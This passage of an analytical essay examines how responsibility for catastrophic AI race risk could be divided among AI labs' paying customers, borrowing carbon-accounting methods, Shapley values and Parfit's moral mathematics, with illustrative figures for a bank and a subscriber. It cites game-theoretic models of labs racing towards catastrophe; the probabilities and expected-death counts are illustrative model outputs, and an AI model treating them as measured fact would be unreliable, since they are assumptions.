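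The choice causes more trouble when a buyer compares labs. OpenAI counts only its own portion of some sales made through partners, so a buyer who pays Microsoft $10 million for OpenAI's models can't calculate its share by dividing that sum by OpenAI's reported revenue. If OpenAI's portion were $2 million, the buyer's share would come out five times too high, and all the customers' shares would add up to more than one. Investors have tried to put the two labs' revenues on the same basis but concluded that the available information did not allow an accurate conversion, according to 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, considers either method acceptable as long as a company sticks to it. That consistency is enough for dividing one lab's risk among its own customers, but an industry-wide rate adds together revenues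 that the two labs count differently.

### Google and other diversified suppliers

Anthropic and OpenAI sell little except AI, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned most of its roughly $350 billion in 2024 revenue from advertising. A bank that spent $10 million on Google's Gemini models would account for less than 0.003% of that revenue, about a tenth of its share of Anthropic's revenue. If risk is divided by total revenue, a shoe company that spent $10 million on search advertisements would have the same share of Google's AI risk as the bank. The proposed Revision A8 to the carbon rules would forbid such company-wide averages for diversified suppliers.

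Dividing Google's risk by its AI revenue alone could fix this, but someone would have to decide what that revenue includes. Google builds Gemini into its search engine, office software and phones. An office that pays for email and documents also gets the model, with no separate price on the invoice. If the risk from Google's part in the race were also 1% and its AI revenue were $20 billion, the rate would be $250 per expected death. On the company's whole revenue, it would be nearly $4,400, which customers would have reason to prefer because it assigns them less risk for each dollar they spend.

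Money also moves between the labs. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, and Fried reports that its payments to SpaceX, which also develops AI, may reach $120.5 billion through 2029. Some of what the bank pays Anthropic will therefore become revenue for Anthropic's competitors, even if the bank chose Claude because it distrusted Google. Adding up every company's revenue to get an industry-wide total would count the money Anthropic pays Google twice, making the denominator too large and every share too small.

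### Free users and discounts

OpenAI has about 1.2 billion weekly users, about 8.5% of whom pay, according to *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026). The other 1.1 billion have a spending share of zero, so even someone who uses the free version all day bears no responsibility on this measure. A subscriber who never uses the product has the same share as any other subscriber.

Assigning free users a share of zero has some justification, because they cost the lab money and the computing that answers their questions cannot train the next model at the same time. But a very large audience helps a lab attract investors and sell advertising. OpenAI's advertising revenue reached a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, a little under a dollar for each free user. The formula assigns the share for that money to the advertisers because they pay it. Even if it went to the people who see the advertisements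 instead, each person's share would be tiny compared with a subscriber's.

Discounts create a more serious problem because they can reverse the expected ranking, giving a smaller share to the customers who have committed most to the lab. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been trying to move business customers into multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel, with a fixed minimum spend and lower prices. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, up from $10.8 billion three months earlier. Suppose two banks use Claude equally. One pays the standard price of $10 million a year and may leave at any time. The other signs for three years and pays $8 million a year. The second bank's share falls to 0.023%, although its guaranteed $24 million is arguably more useful to a lab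 that has to order its computing years ahead.

Some discounts reflect a real difference in use. Anthropic charges less when a customer sends the same material repeatedly, because it can reuse earlier work and needs less computing. A general price cut, like the paper mill's general price rise, does not change buyers' shares. Anthropic estimated that lower prices reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but they changed a customer's share only if the prices that customer paid fell by more or less than the average.

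### Other allocation keys

Spending is one of several possible keys for allocating risk. The table applies five keys to the two banks with equal use, two people on the same $20 plan, and a free user.

| Key | The bank with the long contract and the discount, compared with the other bank | A heavy user of the $20 plan, compared with a light one | A free user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | smaller share | same share | zero |
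| Spending weighted by the lab's riskiness | smaller share | same share | zero |
| Computing used | same share | larger share | above zero |
| Profit gained | larger share | larger, if heavier use brings more profit | above zero, if the use brings profit |
| Influence over the lab | smaller until the contract ends | close to zero for both | close to zero |

A key based on **computing used** treats the two banks alike and counts free users. For much of Anthropic's business, it would give results similar to spending, since 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from charges based on use. The lab bills by the *token*, a piece of text about the size of a short word. At list prices, $10 million buys a trillion tokens of output from the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 model, or 200 billion from Fable 5.1. The two keys agree if Fable needs five times as much computing per token, but not if the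 lab instead earns a higher margin on Fable, and only the lab knows which is the case.

Computing is a flawed allocation key because serving customers uses only a small part of it. Kahn puts Anthropic's cost of serving tokens at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Sacra's figures imply that the company spent $8.9 billion on all computing and infrastructure in that period, so serving customers took about 27%. (Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone, which exceeds Sacra's total. On that figure, the share for customers would be nearer 20%.) Most of the rest goes into developing models, which is the part of the business that drives the race.

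If the bank's money matters because it helps pay for the next model, a better basis for the bank's share might be what the lab has left after serving it. By Kahn's figure, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of the year, before paying for research, salaries and other expenses. With a margin that high, spending is a fair proxy for what the lab has left from most customers who pay by use, but it is much less reliable for customers on flat fees. Someone on a $20 monthly plan who uses $50 of computing leaves the lab $30 worse off and would get a negative share of the risk. Few people would accept that as a measure of responsibility, but it follows if the funding argument is taken literally.

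**Riskiness of the lab.** A buyer who chooses a careful lab over a reckless one seems to deserve a smaller share, and an industry-wide rate can allow for this by giving each lab a weight:

weighted share = (payment × lab's weight) ÷ (sum of every lab's revenue × its weight)

Suppose someone judged a dollar of OpenAI's revenue to be three times as dangerous as a dollar of Anthropic's. OpenAI's revenue is $27 billion and Anthropic's is $35.3 billion, so a customer spending $10 million at OpenAI would have 0.026% of the two labs' combined risk, and a customer spending the same amount at Anthropic would have 0.009%. Someone who thought Anthropic was the more dangerous lab might reverse the weights, which would give Anthropic's customer 0.023% and OpenAI's 0.008%.

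Unlike the others, this key accounts for the fact that a buyer's choice of supplier can matter more than the size of its bill. But it depends on a comparison about which well-informed people reach opposite conclusions, and a lab would have a strong incentive to lobby whoever set the weights. It does not change how a single lab's risk is divided among its customers, because the same weight applies to all of them.

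**Profit gained.** Many people feel that those who profit from a danger should bear more responsibility for it. If Claude saves each of the two banks $30 million of work, the first is $20 million better off after paying the lab and the second, with its discount, $22 million. The second bank would then get the larger share, the opposite of the result under the spending formula. A software company that lost money on its AI product would get no share, however much it had paid the lab.

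This key is the hardest to calculate in practice. Sacra mentions that the accounting firm PwC used Claude to cut one insurance process from ten weeks to ten days. To calculate the resulting profit, an auditor would need to know what the staff did with the time they saved, whether rivals made the same saving, and how much of the gain was passed on to customers through lower prices. A hospital might save lives without earning anything from it. The auditor would have to settle these questions for all 11,900 large customers before any of them could learn its share, because each share depends on the total.

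Customers have no formal power over Anthropic. After the share sale, a company belonging to the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake may choose the majority of the board. Customers can leave, however. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Its reason was commercial, but a customer could threaten to do the same over safety.

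Influence might grow with the square of a customer's spending, because a lab will listen to a very large customer when it would not listen to many small ones. An average member of the top five pays about 176 times as much as the bank, so under this rule it would have roughly 31,000 times the influence. The square is only an illustration, but any similar rule would concentrate nearly all of the responsibility on a few companies and leave the subscriber with practically none. This is reasonable for identifying who could get the lab to change course, but it loses the main advantage of dividing responsibility by spending, which is that small buyers cannot excuse themselves.

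Organizations can also influence a lab without being its customers. Amazon and Google can put pressure on Anthropic as its investors and suppliers, regardless of what they buy from it. A government that can delay a model's release may have more influence over a lab than its five largest customers together, even if the government buys nothing from the lab.

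## Whether catastrophic risk can be divided like emissions

The figures for the bank and the subscriber assume a total risk and split it among buyers by their share of revenue. Carbon accountants can split a supplier's tonnes this way because emissions are unusually easy to divide. Engineers can measure them, each tonne of CO2e does about the same damage, and the total damage is roughly proportional to the total tonnes. A company that emits 1% of the tonnes therefore does about 1% of the harm. It is far from clear that a buyer who supplies 1% of a lab's revenue adds 1% of its risk.

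### Why tonnes divide so well

Measuring emissions is often simple arithmetic. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems* (2025), which divides a grid's emissions among its power stations and electricity users, multiplies each station's output by its emissions per megawatt-hour. A station that generates 500 megawatt-hours at 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour has emitted 450 tonnes, and an auditor can check both the output and the rate. Assigning responsibility for emissions is harder because, as *Double Counting in Supply Chain Carbon Footprinting* points out, supply-chain emissions are largely the joint result of several firms' efforts. But the firms can agree on how much was emitted even if they dispute who is responsible for it.

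Harm is not exactly proportional to tonnes emitted, because each extra tonne of carbon dioxide in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before. This became a practical problem in the 1990s, during the negotiations that led to the Kyoto Protocol. Brazil proposed to the UNFCCC, the UN's climate convention, that countries cut their emissions in proportion to their responsibility for global warming. The proposal based responsibility on the rise in temperature instead of on emissions, which meant dividing a total that was not a simple sum. In *Attribution of Responsibility for Climate Change*, Enting multiplies a country's emissions in each year by the warming that one more tonne in that year would have caused, then adds up the results.

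Trudinger and Enting (2005), in *Comparison of formalisms for attributing responsibility for climate change*, tried seven methods and found that the results typically differed by no more than a few percent. For warming in 2000, the choice of method mattered about a fifth as much as other choices, such as which climate model to use. *Calculating historical contributions to climate change* treats whether to include the non-linear effects or simplify them away as a political decision. Because the results differ so little, carbon accountants can add up tonnes as if warming were proportional to emissions, with little loss of accuracy. Spending on AI could be added up in the same way if risk rose as smoothly with spending as temperature does with emissions.

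### A probability with no meter

The race risk is the chance of something that may happen once or never. If no catastrophe comes, nobody will learn whether the chance was 1% or 10%. The risk can't be measured directly, so estimates of it rely on expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assessed the danger from competition among AI developers by surveying 272 experts. One respondent expected market pressure to make firms release models even when they knew that serious harm was probable. Another thought the industry could make the race less intense with some very easy measures.

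Probabilities also don't add up the way tonnes do. If two labs each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, their combined chance is 19%, because adding the two counts the 1% chance that both would cause one twice. The gap between the sum and the combined risk widens as the risk grows. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that this race carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a scenario figure from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. If the labs contribute equally to the danger, each would have a 37% chance of causing a catastrophe on its own, and those chances add up to 111% rather than 75%.

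Accountants could get around this by dividing the cumulative hazard, H, which does add up:

chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

A 75% chance corresponds to a hazard of 1.39, or 0.46 for each of the three labs. This objection is sound but minor, because the correction hardly matters at the 1% used for the bank and the subscriber. Two independent risks of 0.5% combine to 0.9975%.

Thresholds are a bigger problem. In the model of Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger depends on D, the distance by which the most capable AI has outrun the level that current safety research and institutions can handle:

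hazard = 0 if D ≤ 0

hazard = λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0

The first term, λ₀, is a jump in the hazard that may occur as soon as AI crosses the line, and the second, φ(D), grows as AI moves further past it. A payment that takes a lab from far below the line to just below it adds nothing to the hazard. The next payment could add all of λ₀, even if it is the same size and comes from a more cautious customer. Dollars are then not interchangeable in the way that tonnes of emissions are.

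D depends only on the leading lab's capability. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) had made the same assumption two months earlier in *Racing to Ruin*, which models a disaster that strikes when the technology crosses an unknown point. Under this assumption, a rival just behind the leader adds no direct risk. Suppose the risk in percentage points equals the leader's capability, and the leader has reached 10 and its rival 9. Removing the rival would leave the risk at 10 points, while removing the leader would lower it to 9. If each lab is responsible only for the risk that its removal would eliminate, the leader accounts for one point and the rival for none, so nine points are assigned to neither.

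### How one lab changes another's speed

A rival that adds no direct risk may still make the leader hurry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a lab that delays a model for extra testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one side races, its opponents become more likely to race too.

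A decision at Anthropic shows how AI companies can influence each other's safety commitments. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its models far outstripped safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

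Gan's model quantifies such reactions among three labs, each of which decides how much of its computing power to devote to research. Faster research improves a lab's chance of winning the market but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. When the labs race, they put half of their computing power into research and finish in 18 months. If they all worked at the pace that maximizes their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

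If only one lab slows to that pace, its rivals ease off from 50% of their computing to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If the rivals continued at full speed, the risk would be about 61% under the model's equations. The lone lab achieves 27% of the benefit of a common slowdown, so three such decisions, each judged on its own, account for 81%. The other 19% depends on the labs acting jointly, so it can't be attributed to any one of them.

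Rivals can also respond to a slowdown by speeding up. Gan finds that they do so when one lab slows slightly and the prize for winning is small compared with the rest of the labs' value. Anthropic argues in its current safety policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful labs would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic has an interest in believing this because it wants to keep building, but the argument could still be right. If it is, some labs' separate contributions to the risk are negative.

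### Added compared with what?

Measuring the risk a model adds requires a baseline, and developers have not agreed on one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that many of them now assess *marginal risk*, the difference between the risk with their model and the risk in some baseline. Some use human performance as the baseline, and others use an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparing new models with older ones can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. If ten generations of models each add half a percentage point of risk, each assessment shows a small increase, but the total increase is five points.

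Gan's results show how much the baseline matters. The racing labs' 75% stays the same in every row below, and only the comparison changes.

| Compared with | Chance of catastrophe there | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| No frontier development | 0% | 75 points |
| Three labs at the best common pace | 6% | 69 points |
| Three labs at the best common pace that delays them by at most a year | 47% | 28 points |
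| Two racing labs instead of three | 53% | 22 points |
| Three labs, one of which slows down | 57% | 18 points |

The second row matches race risk most closely. The first is too broad because it includes the danger that would remain if the labs stopped competing. A bank that wants to know how much risk its own supplier adds would need the last two rows, which depend on guesses about how the other labs would respond. The total that customers would have to share varies by a factor of four across the rows. The figures also come from one illustrative model. When Gan assumes a 25% risk at full speed, the second row falls from 69 points to 21.

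### The Shapley value

Cooperative game theory has a standard way to divide a total when each party's contribution depends on who else takes part. Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, introduced it in 1951. Imagine that the buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and that each answers for the rise in risk at the moment it arrives. A buyer's Shapley value is its average over every possible order:

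φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of buyers, and the sum runs over every group S that excludes buyer i. The function v(S) is the risk if only the buyers in S paid, minus the risk if nobody paid. The last bracket is the change in risk when buyer i joins S, and the factor in front is the proportion of all possible orders of the buyers in which exactly the members of S come before i.

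It is the only rule with all four of these properties:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole risk.
- **Symmetry:** two buyers who would make the same difference to every group get the same share.
- **Null player:** a buyer who makes no difference to any group gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if the total is the sum of two separate risks, a buyer's share of the sum is the sum of its shares.

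The same rule can divide a risk among labs. With the leader at 10 and the rival at 9, the rule assigns whichever lab arrives first points equal to its full capability. The leader adds ten points if it comes first and one if it comes second, for an average of 5.5. The rival adds nine or none, for an average of 4.5. Together these shares cover all ten points, including the nine that neither lab accounted for on its own.

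Gan applies this kind of averaging to causes instead of labs. Labs race partly because of the prize for arriving early and partly because each lab ignores the danger it creates for the others. Removing the prize first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the possible reduction. Removing the other cause first lowers the risk to 33%, and the prize then accounts for only 39% of the reduction. The prize's average share over both orders is 65%. Reporting only one order could make the prize look like nearly the whole problem or a minor part of it.

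### Three buyers

Suppose a lab has three customers. A pays 50, B pays 30 and C pays 20. If every unit of revenue adds the same amount of risk, c, then a buyer who pays p adds c × p no matter who arrived before it. Its Shapley value, which is the average of the risk it adds over all orders of arrival, is therefore also c × p. The total is c × 100, so the Shapley shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, the same as the spending shares.

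Suppose that all of the risk comes from the lab's next model, and that the lab can train it only if revenue reaches some minimum. If we add the buyers' payments one at a time in a given order, the buyer whose payment brings the total to that minimum is responsible for all of the risk in that order.

| Revenue the lab needs | A (pays 50) | B (pays 30) | C (pays 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum, risk proportional to revenue | 50% | 30% | 20% |
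| 60 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 75 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 90 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

With a minimum of 60, A's money brings the total to the minimum whenever A arrives second or third, which happens in four of the six possible orders. B and C each do this in one order, when they arrive second, after A. B pays 50% more than C, but they get the same share because either one's money is enough when added to A's. With a minimum of 75, the lab needs both A and B, and C's money never makes a difference. With a minimum of 90, the lab needs all three, so the smallest buyer bears as much responsibility as the largest.

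These figures are averages over the different orders in which the buyers might have paid, and they can differ from the effect of one buyer leaving after everyone has paid. With a minimum of 60, the lab could lose either B or C and still train the model.

Spending shares match Shapley shares whenever the risk is proportional to revenue. This requires that the total exclude any risk that would exist without customers, that every dollar add the same amount of risk, and that it not matter which customer pays it. The first requirement is doubtful for Anthropic. If its cash reserves are enough to train its next model, no customer's spending adds to the risk from that model, so every customer's Shapley share of that risk is zero.

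### What happened with emissions

Several teams have used the Shapley value to divide supply-chain emissions. *Incentives and Emission Responsibility Allocation in Supply Chains* proposes a Shapley value scheme that is "footprint-balanced", meaning that the firms' shares add up to the actual emissions with no double counting. The scheme is transparent, easy to compute, and the only one with certain properties that suit the setting. It also gives suppliers a good incentive to cut pollution when they don't disclose what the cuts would cost. Among all footprint-balanced schemes, it minimizes the worst-case gap between actual pollution and the socially best level. Gopalakrishnan's doctoral thesis, *Essays on sustainable operations management*, reports the same result.

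In GHG Protocol's coal example, three companies each reported the same 105 tonnes. If each is responsible for the whole amount, the first company counted adds 105 tonnes and the others add nothing. The Shapley value averages these additions over every order in which the companies could be counted, so it assigns each company 35 tonnes. The shares then total 105 tonnes with no overlap, and every company still bears some responsibility.

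Sosic, Cui and colleagues show in *Allocation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Supply Chains* that their version of the problem has a nonempty *core*, meaning that at least one division of the emissions assigns no group of firms more than it would be responsible for on its own. An AI lab's customers may have no such division. If the lab needs 90 in customer spending before it creates any risk, and each customer spends less than that, then no customer alone would cause any risk. Each customer's share would have to be zero, but the shares must add up to the total risk.

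The Shapley value has alternatives, and a mathematical rule is unique only once people have agreed on the properties they want it to have. Gopalakrishnan's thesis and *Consistent Allocation of Emission Responsibility in Fossil Fuel Supply Chains* use the nucleolus, another rule from game theory, to allocate responsibility for the upstream emissions of Canadian energy projects. In *Network-based allocation of responsibility for greenhouse gas emissions*, van den Ende, Mandel and Rusinowska start from other axioms and conclude that a firm's responsibility for emissions should decrease exponentially with their distance from it in the chain. *A unified cooperative model for environmental costs in supply chains* (Ciardiello, Genovese and Simpson, 2018) keeps the Shapley value but considers three different principles of responsibility that could determine its inputs.

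All of these schemes need the function v. The power-grid researchers can calculate it by running a model of the grid with only some of the stations and users connected and adding up the emissions. This takes a lot of computation, since 30 participants form more than a billion possible groups, so they used deep learning. Nobody has a comparable model of the AI race that could recalculate the risk with a buyer, such as a bank, removed.

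The incentive result is also hard to apply to AI race risk. A supplier can lower its emissions by buying a cleaner boiler, but if responsibility is allocated by spending, the bank can lower its share only by paying the lab less, even if it could do more good by pressing the lab to take fewer risks.

### Whether a rough rule is good enough

A defender of spending shares could reply that nobody knows the risk function, and that a proportional rule is the sensible choice until somebody does. A simple model gives this reply some support. Suppose the lab needs some minimum revenue, and any figure from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Customers who together pay 80 then have an 80% chance of providing enough, and those who pay 20 have a 20% chance. Expected risk is therefore proportional to revenue, and the expected Shapley shares of three customers paying 50, 30 and 20 are exactly 50%, 30% and 20%.

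Knowing more about the minimum changes the shares little unless it leaves only a narrow range. If the minimum lies somewhere between 60 and 100, the shares are 46%, 33% and 21%. If it is known to be above 80, each customer's share is again a third.

Real labs also have far more than three customers, which makes thresholds less important. If one buyer supplies 10% of revenue and millions of tiny buyers supply the rest, the large buyer's Shapley share is 11.1% whenever the minimum the lab needs is between 10% and 90% of its revenue. None of Anthropic's customers supplies more than 10%, so for a firm the size of the bank, the Shapley share should be close to the share of spending unless the lab needs almost none of its revenue or almost all of it.

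All of these calculations assume that risk depends only on the lab's revenue, which is a more serious weakness of a proportional rule than the jumps. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of danger, racing and careful pacing can each sustain itself. Two labs with the same technology and the same profits might do either, depending on what each expects of the other. We cannot predict which they will do from their customers' payments.

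Proportional shares are also much less reliable between labs than within one. Suppose the leader, at 10, earns $30 billion a year and its rival, at 9, earns $70 billion. An industry-wide rate based on revenue would assign the leader's customers 30% of the risk, but the Shapley value assigns them 55%, which is nearly three times as much risk per dollar paid as it assigns the rival's customers.

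## A buyer's average share and the difference its purchase makes

Allocating responsibility by spending share assigns every buyer the same amount of a lab's risk per dollar spent. A bank deciding whether to renew its contract needs to know its marginal effect instead, which is how much the risk would change if the bank left. The average can greatly overstate or understate that effect, as the philosopher Derek Parfit showed in 1984 with two stories about trapped miners.

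### Two rescue missions

In both stories, floodwater is rising around a hundred miners. A lift can bring them up only if at least four people stand on a platform and weigh down its levers.

In the first story, five people are ready to stand on a platform to save a hundred miners. One of them, whom we'll call Ana, could instead go elsewhere and save ten people by herself. If all five stand on the platform, each one's share is 20 lives, which is more than ten, so Ana should stay if her share is what counts. But the other four would save the miners without her, so if she stays, the ten people elsewhere die and no additional miners are saved.

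In the second story, only four people can reach the platform, and Ana is one of them. She could save fifty people elsewhere. Her share of the hundred miners would be 25, so by the same reasoning she should leave. If she does, she saves fifty people, and all hundred miners die.

| | First mission | Second mission |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's share of the miners if she joins | 20 | 25 |
| Extra miners who live because she joins | 0 | 100 |
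| People she could save elsewhere | 10 | 50 |
| Better choice | go elsewhere | join |

Parfit called this reasoning the share-of-the-total view. Including Ana's effect on the other rescuers' shares can repair it. In the first mission, her arrival cuts each of the other four rescuers' shares from 25 lives to 20, a total loss of 20 that cancels her own share of 20. In the second, it raises each of the other three rescuers' shares from zero to 25, and those 75 lives plus her own 25 make 100.

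The repaired figures are right, but they are marginal effects and no longer add up to the number of lives saved. In the first mission, if all five join, each saves nobody. In the second, each of the four rescuers saves a hundred people, which would add up to 400. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, concludes that dividing a group's achievement by the size of the group tells us nothing of moral importance.

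The Shapley value has the same problem, since it also credits Ana with 20 lives in the first mission and 25 in the second. These may be sensible ways to divide the credit afterwards, but they are a bad guide for Ana when she is deciding what to do.

Suppose Anthropic has a waiting list for computing capacity. The bank's share of 0.028% came to about 22,700 expected deaths at the illustrative 1% risk. If the bank cancels, its assigned deaths drop to zero, but the next customer takes the capacity and Anthropic earns as much as before. The bank's managers have spent months moving its software to another supplier without making anyone safer. They could have used that time to press for better safety testing, though this would not have changed the bank's spending share.

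Suppose that four large customers, including the bank, could together persuade the lab to delay a dangerous model, but that the lab would ignore any three of them. The bank's share of the delay is a quarter. Its managers might decide that a quarter of a delay isn't worth the trouble, but if the bank stays out, the lab won't delay the model.

### Whether taking part can matter anyway

Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. In another of his cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter makes a difference, since the man would have died anyway, but Parfit held that both act wrongly. A lab's customers may be in a similar position if the lab could keep racing after losing any one of them but not after losing them all.

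Eggleston (2003), in *Does Participation Matter?*, argues that Parfit is inconsistent about whether participation matters. Parfit gives the unneeded fifth rescuer no credit for helping to save the miners but blames the second shooter for taking part in a killing, although neither changed the outcome. If participation matters in one case, it should matter in the other. Eggleston finds some support in American law for the view that it matters. Courts have held each party liable for all of an indivisible injury when either party's act would have caused it. However, this rule assigns each party the whole harm rather than a share.

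Petersson (2004) gives two replies in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*. First, Parfit rejected a claim about how much participation is worth. Ana can think there is some value in joining a rescue without thinking that it equals saving 20 lives or outweighs saving the ten people elsewhere. Second, the shooters did more than belong to a group. Each fired a bullet that was enough to kill, and this is a causal link to the death even if it made no difference to whether the man died. In Petersson's example of overfishing, the crew of each trawler might truthfully say that the cod would have disappeared without their catch, but their catch was still part of how the cod disappeared.

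Petersson seems right that Parfit's two positions are compatible, so the bank's payments may matter even if the lab would have replaced them the next day. But this gives no reason to think they matter to the extent of 0.028%. Petersson notes that the wrongness of taking part can differ between members of a group, and the argument doesn't tie it to what each member paid.

### Two kinds of carbon accounting

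Carbon accountants have a name for each kind of figure. Brander (2021), in *The most important GHG accounting concept you may not have heard of*, calls a method *attributional* if it assigns emissions to companies, countries or products by a fixed rule. Corporate and national inventories are attributional. A *consequential* method estimates how much total emissions change because of a decision. (Some accountants now prefer "allocational" for the first kind, as Gillenwater (2025) does in *The differences between allocational and consequential greenhouse gas accounting*.)

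Brander illustrates the difference with Scottish whisky. Distilleries used to pass their leftover grain on to farmers, who fed it to livestock. When the distilleries began burning the grain in place of fossil fuel, the emissions in their inventories fell. The farmers had to buy soy meal instead, and growing more soy contributes to deforestation abroad, but the distilleries' accounts do not include the resulting emissions. A reader asked whether reporting Scopes 1 and 3 would solve the problem. Brander said it would not, because the distillery's figures for both would fall while total emissions rose.

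A bank could make its share of AI risk look smaller in the same way. It might cancel its Claude contract and have its staff use the Gemini model that comes free with their office software. Its share of Anthropic's risk would fall to zero, and no invoice would show a payment for Gemini. But the bank would still be using a frontier lab's model and giving Google a reason to put more AI into its software.

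A consequential estimate would count both effects, but its result depends on the baseline. Nobody can measure what would have happened to the distilleries' grain if it hadn't been burned. Another reader suggested that it might have been left to rot, giving off methane, and Brander agreed that burning it would then avoid those emissions.

Brander thinks both kinds of method are necessary. Attributional methods are suitable for allocating responsibility, which still need not involve blame, and for setting targets and tracking progress. Anyone who plans to cut emissions should also check the plan with a consequential method, and readers should distrust a claimed reduction that rests on an inventory alone. By this standard, a spending share could be a legitimate way to divide AI risk among buyers, but the bank could not use it to decide whether to cancel its contract.

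Brander also warns against mixing the two methods in one calculation. For example, the British government's guidance once let companies subtract the landfill emissions they avoided by recycling. The resulting totals measured neither what the companies had emitted nor what any particular decision had changed.

### The average American's emissions

In 2011 the philosopher John Nolt used average attribution to estimate the harm that one person does to the climate. Kawall (2011), in *Future Harms and Current Offspring*, sets out the sum. An average American accounts for about one two-billionth of the greenhouse gases behind climate change. Climate change will cause the suffering or death of about two billion people over the next thousand years. Multiplying the two figures gives one person:

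2 billion people × 1 ÷ 2 billion = 1 person

If climate change harms four billion people, the answer becomes two. This calculation has the same form as the one that assigned half an expected death to a chatbot subscriber, except that it allocates harm by tonnes emitted instead of dollars spent.

Kawall objects that causing a two-billionth of the harm to each of two billion people may not be equivalent to causing the whole harm to one person. Giving one person a lethal dose of poison kills that person, but dividing the same dose among two billion people probably hurts nobody. The averaging method would treat the two acts as equally bad.

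This is a good objection to averaging as a general rule, but it is weaker against Nolt's use of it. If two billion poisoners each spread a lethal dose over the same two billion people, every victim receives a full dose and dies, which is an average of one death per poisoner. Kawall accepts that one person's emissions do their harm in combination with other people's, and concludes that individuals would do better to work for policies that cut everyone's emissions. An American who tried to live with almost no emissions might lose a job and health insurance while changing very little. Someone preoccupied with reducing a personal total might also neglect politics, and so could a buyer who watches only its share of spending.

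Gruber, in *Climate Change, Consequentialism, and Difficulties for the Participation-Adjusted Utility Solution*, objects to an earlier step in Nolt's method, which must identify a group that did the harm before it can give each member a share. American emitters have no common decision procedure, and many deny that they are contributing to anything. If any set of people counts as a group, a single driver belongs to millions of overlapping groups (all the emitters, all of them except one neighbour, and so on) and gets a share of the harm from each.

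The group is slightly easier to identify for AI buyers, because invoices show who a lab's customers are. But those customers do not make decisions together, and the bank belongs to several groups at once. Its share of responsibility depends on whether the group is one lab's customers or the whole industry's.

For carbon, the average harm per tonne is fairly close to the harm from one additional tonne. *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming* estimates that burning a trillion tonnes of carbon will cause about a billion early deaths, an average of one death for every 1,000 tonnes of carbon, or 3,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. *The mortality cost of carbon* estimates how many more people will die by 2100 if the world emits one more tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020, and finds one death for every 4,434 tonnes. An average American's lifetime emissions of 1,276 tonnes would cause 0.34 deaths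 by the first estimate and 0.29 by the second.

The two estimates are close partly by luck, since the first is only meant to be right to within a factor of ten and they count deaths over different periods. Still, we would expect them to be close if harm is roughly proportional to tonnes emitted. Nolt's figure is higher than both, but it includes serious suffering as well as death and covers a thousand years, so the gap doesn't show that averaging gave a wrong answer.

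### When the two figures agree

Many people feel that $10 million is too little to affect a race that costs hundreds of billions. Similarly, the philosophers Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong claim that one person's greenhouse gas emissions never make a difference. *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020) replies that if a large quantity of gas does harm and a small enough quantity does not, then adding gas one molecule at a time must at some point turn a harmless quantity into a harmful one. Some increments must therefore matter, even if nobody knows which.

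When nobody knows which increment matters, the usual approach is to multiply the size of the harm by the chance of causing it. In Chappell's example, a 0.002% chance of a million deaths is as bad as 20 certain deaths, so people should do as much to prevent the small chance as they would to prevent the 20 deaths. Nye's *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?* uses this approach to explain why people should avoid acts that almost certainly make no difference to the environment.

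In some cases, the expected effect equals the average share. Suppose a lab orders one new computing cluster for every $1 billion of yearly sales. Most customers could leave without affecting the number of clusters. But if the bank has no idea how close sales are to the next billion, its $10 million has a 1% chance of pushing them past it. Its expected effect is therefore 1% of a cluster. Its average share is the same, because $10 million is 1% of the $1 billion in sales behind each cluster.

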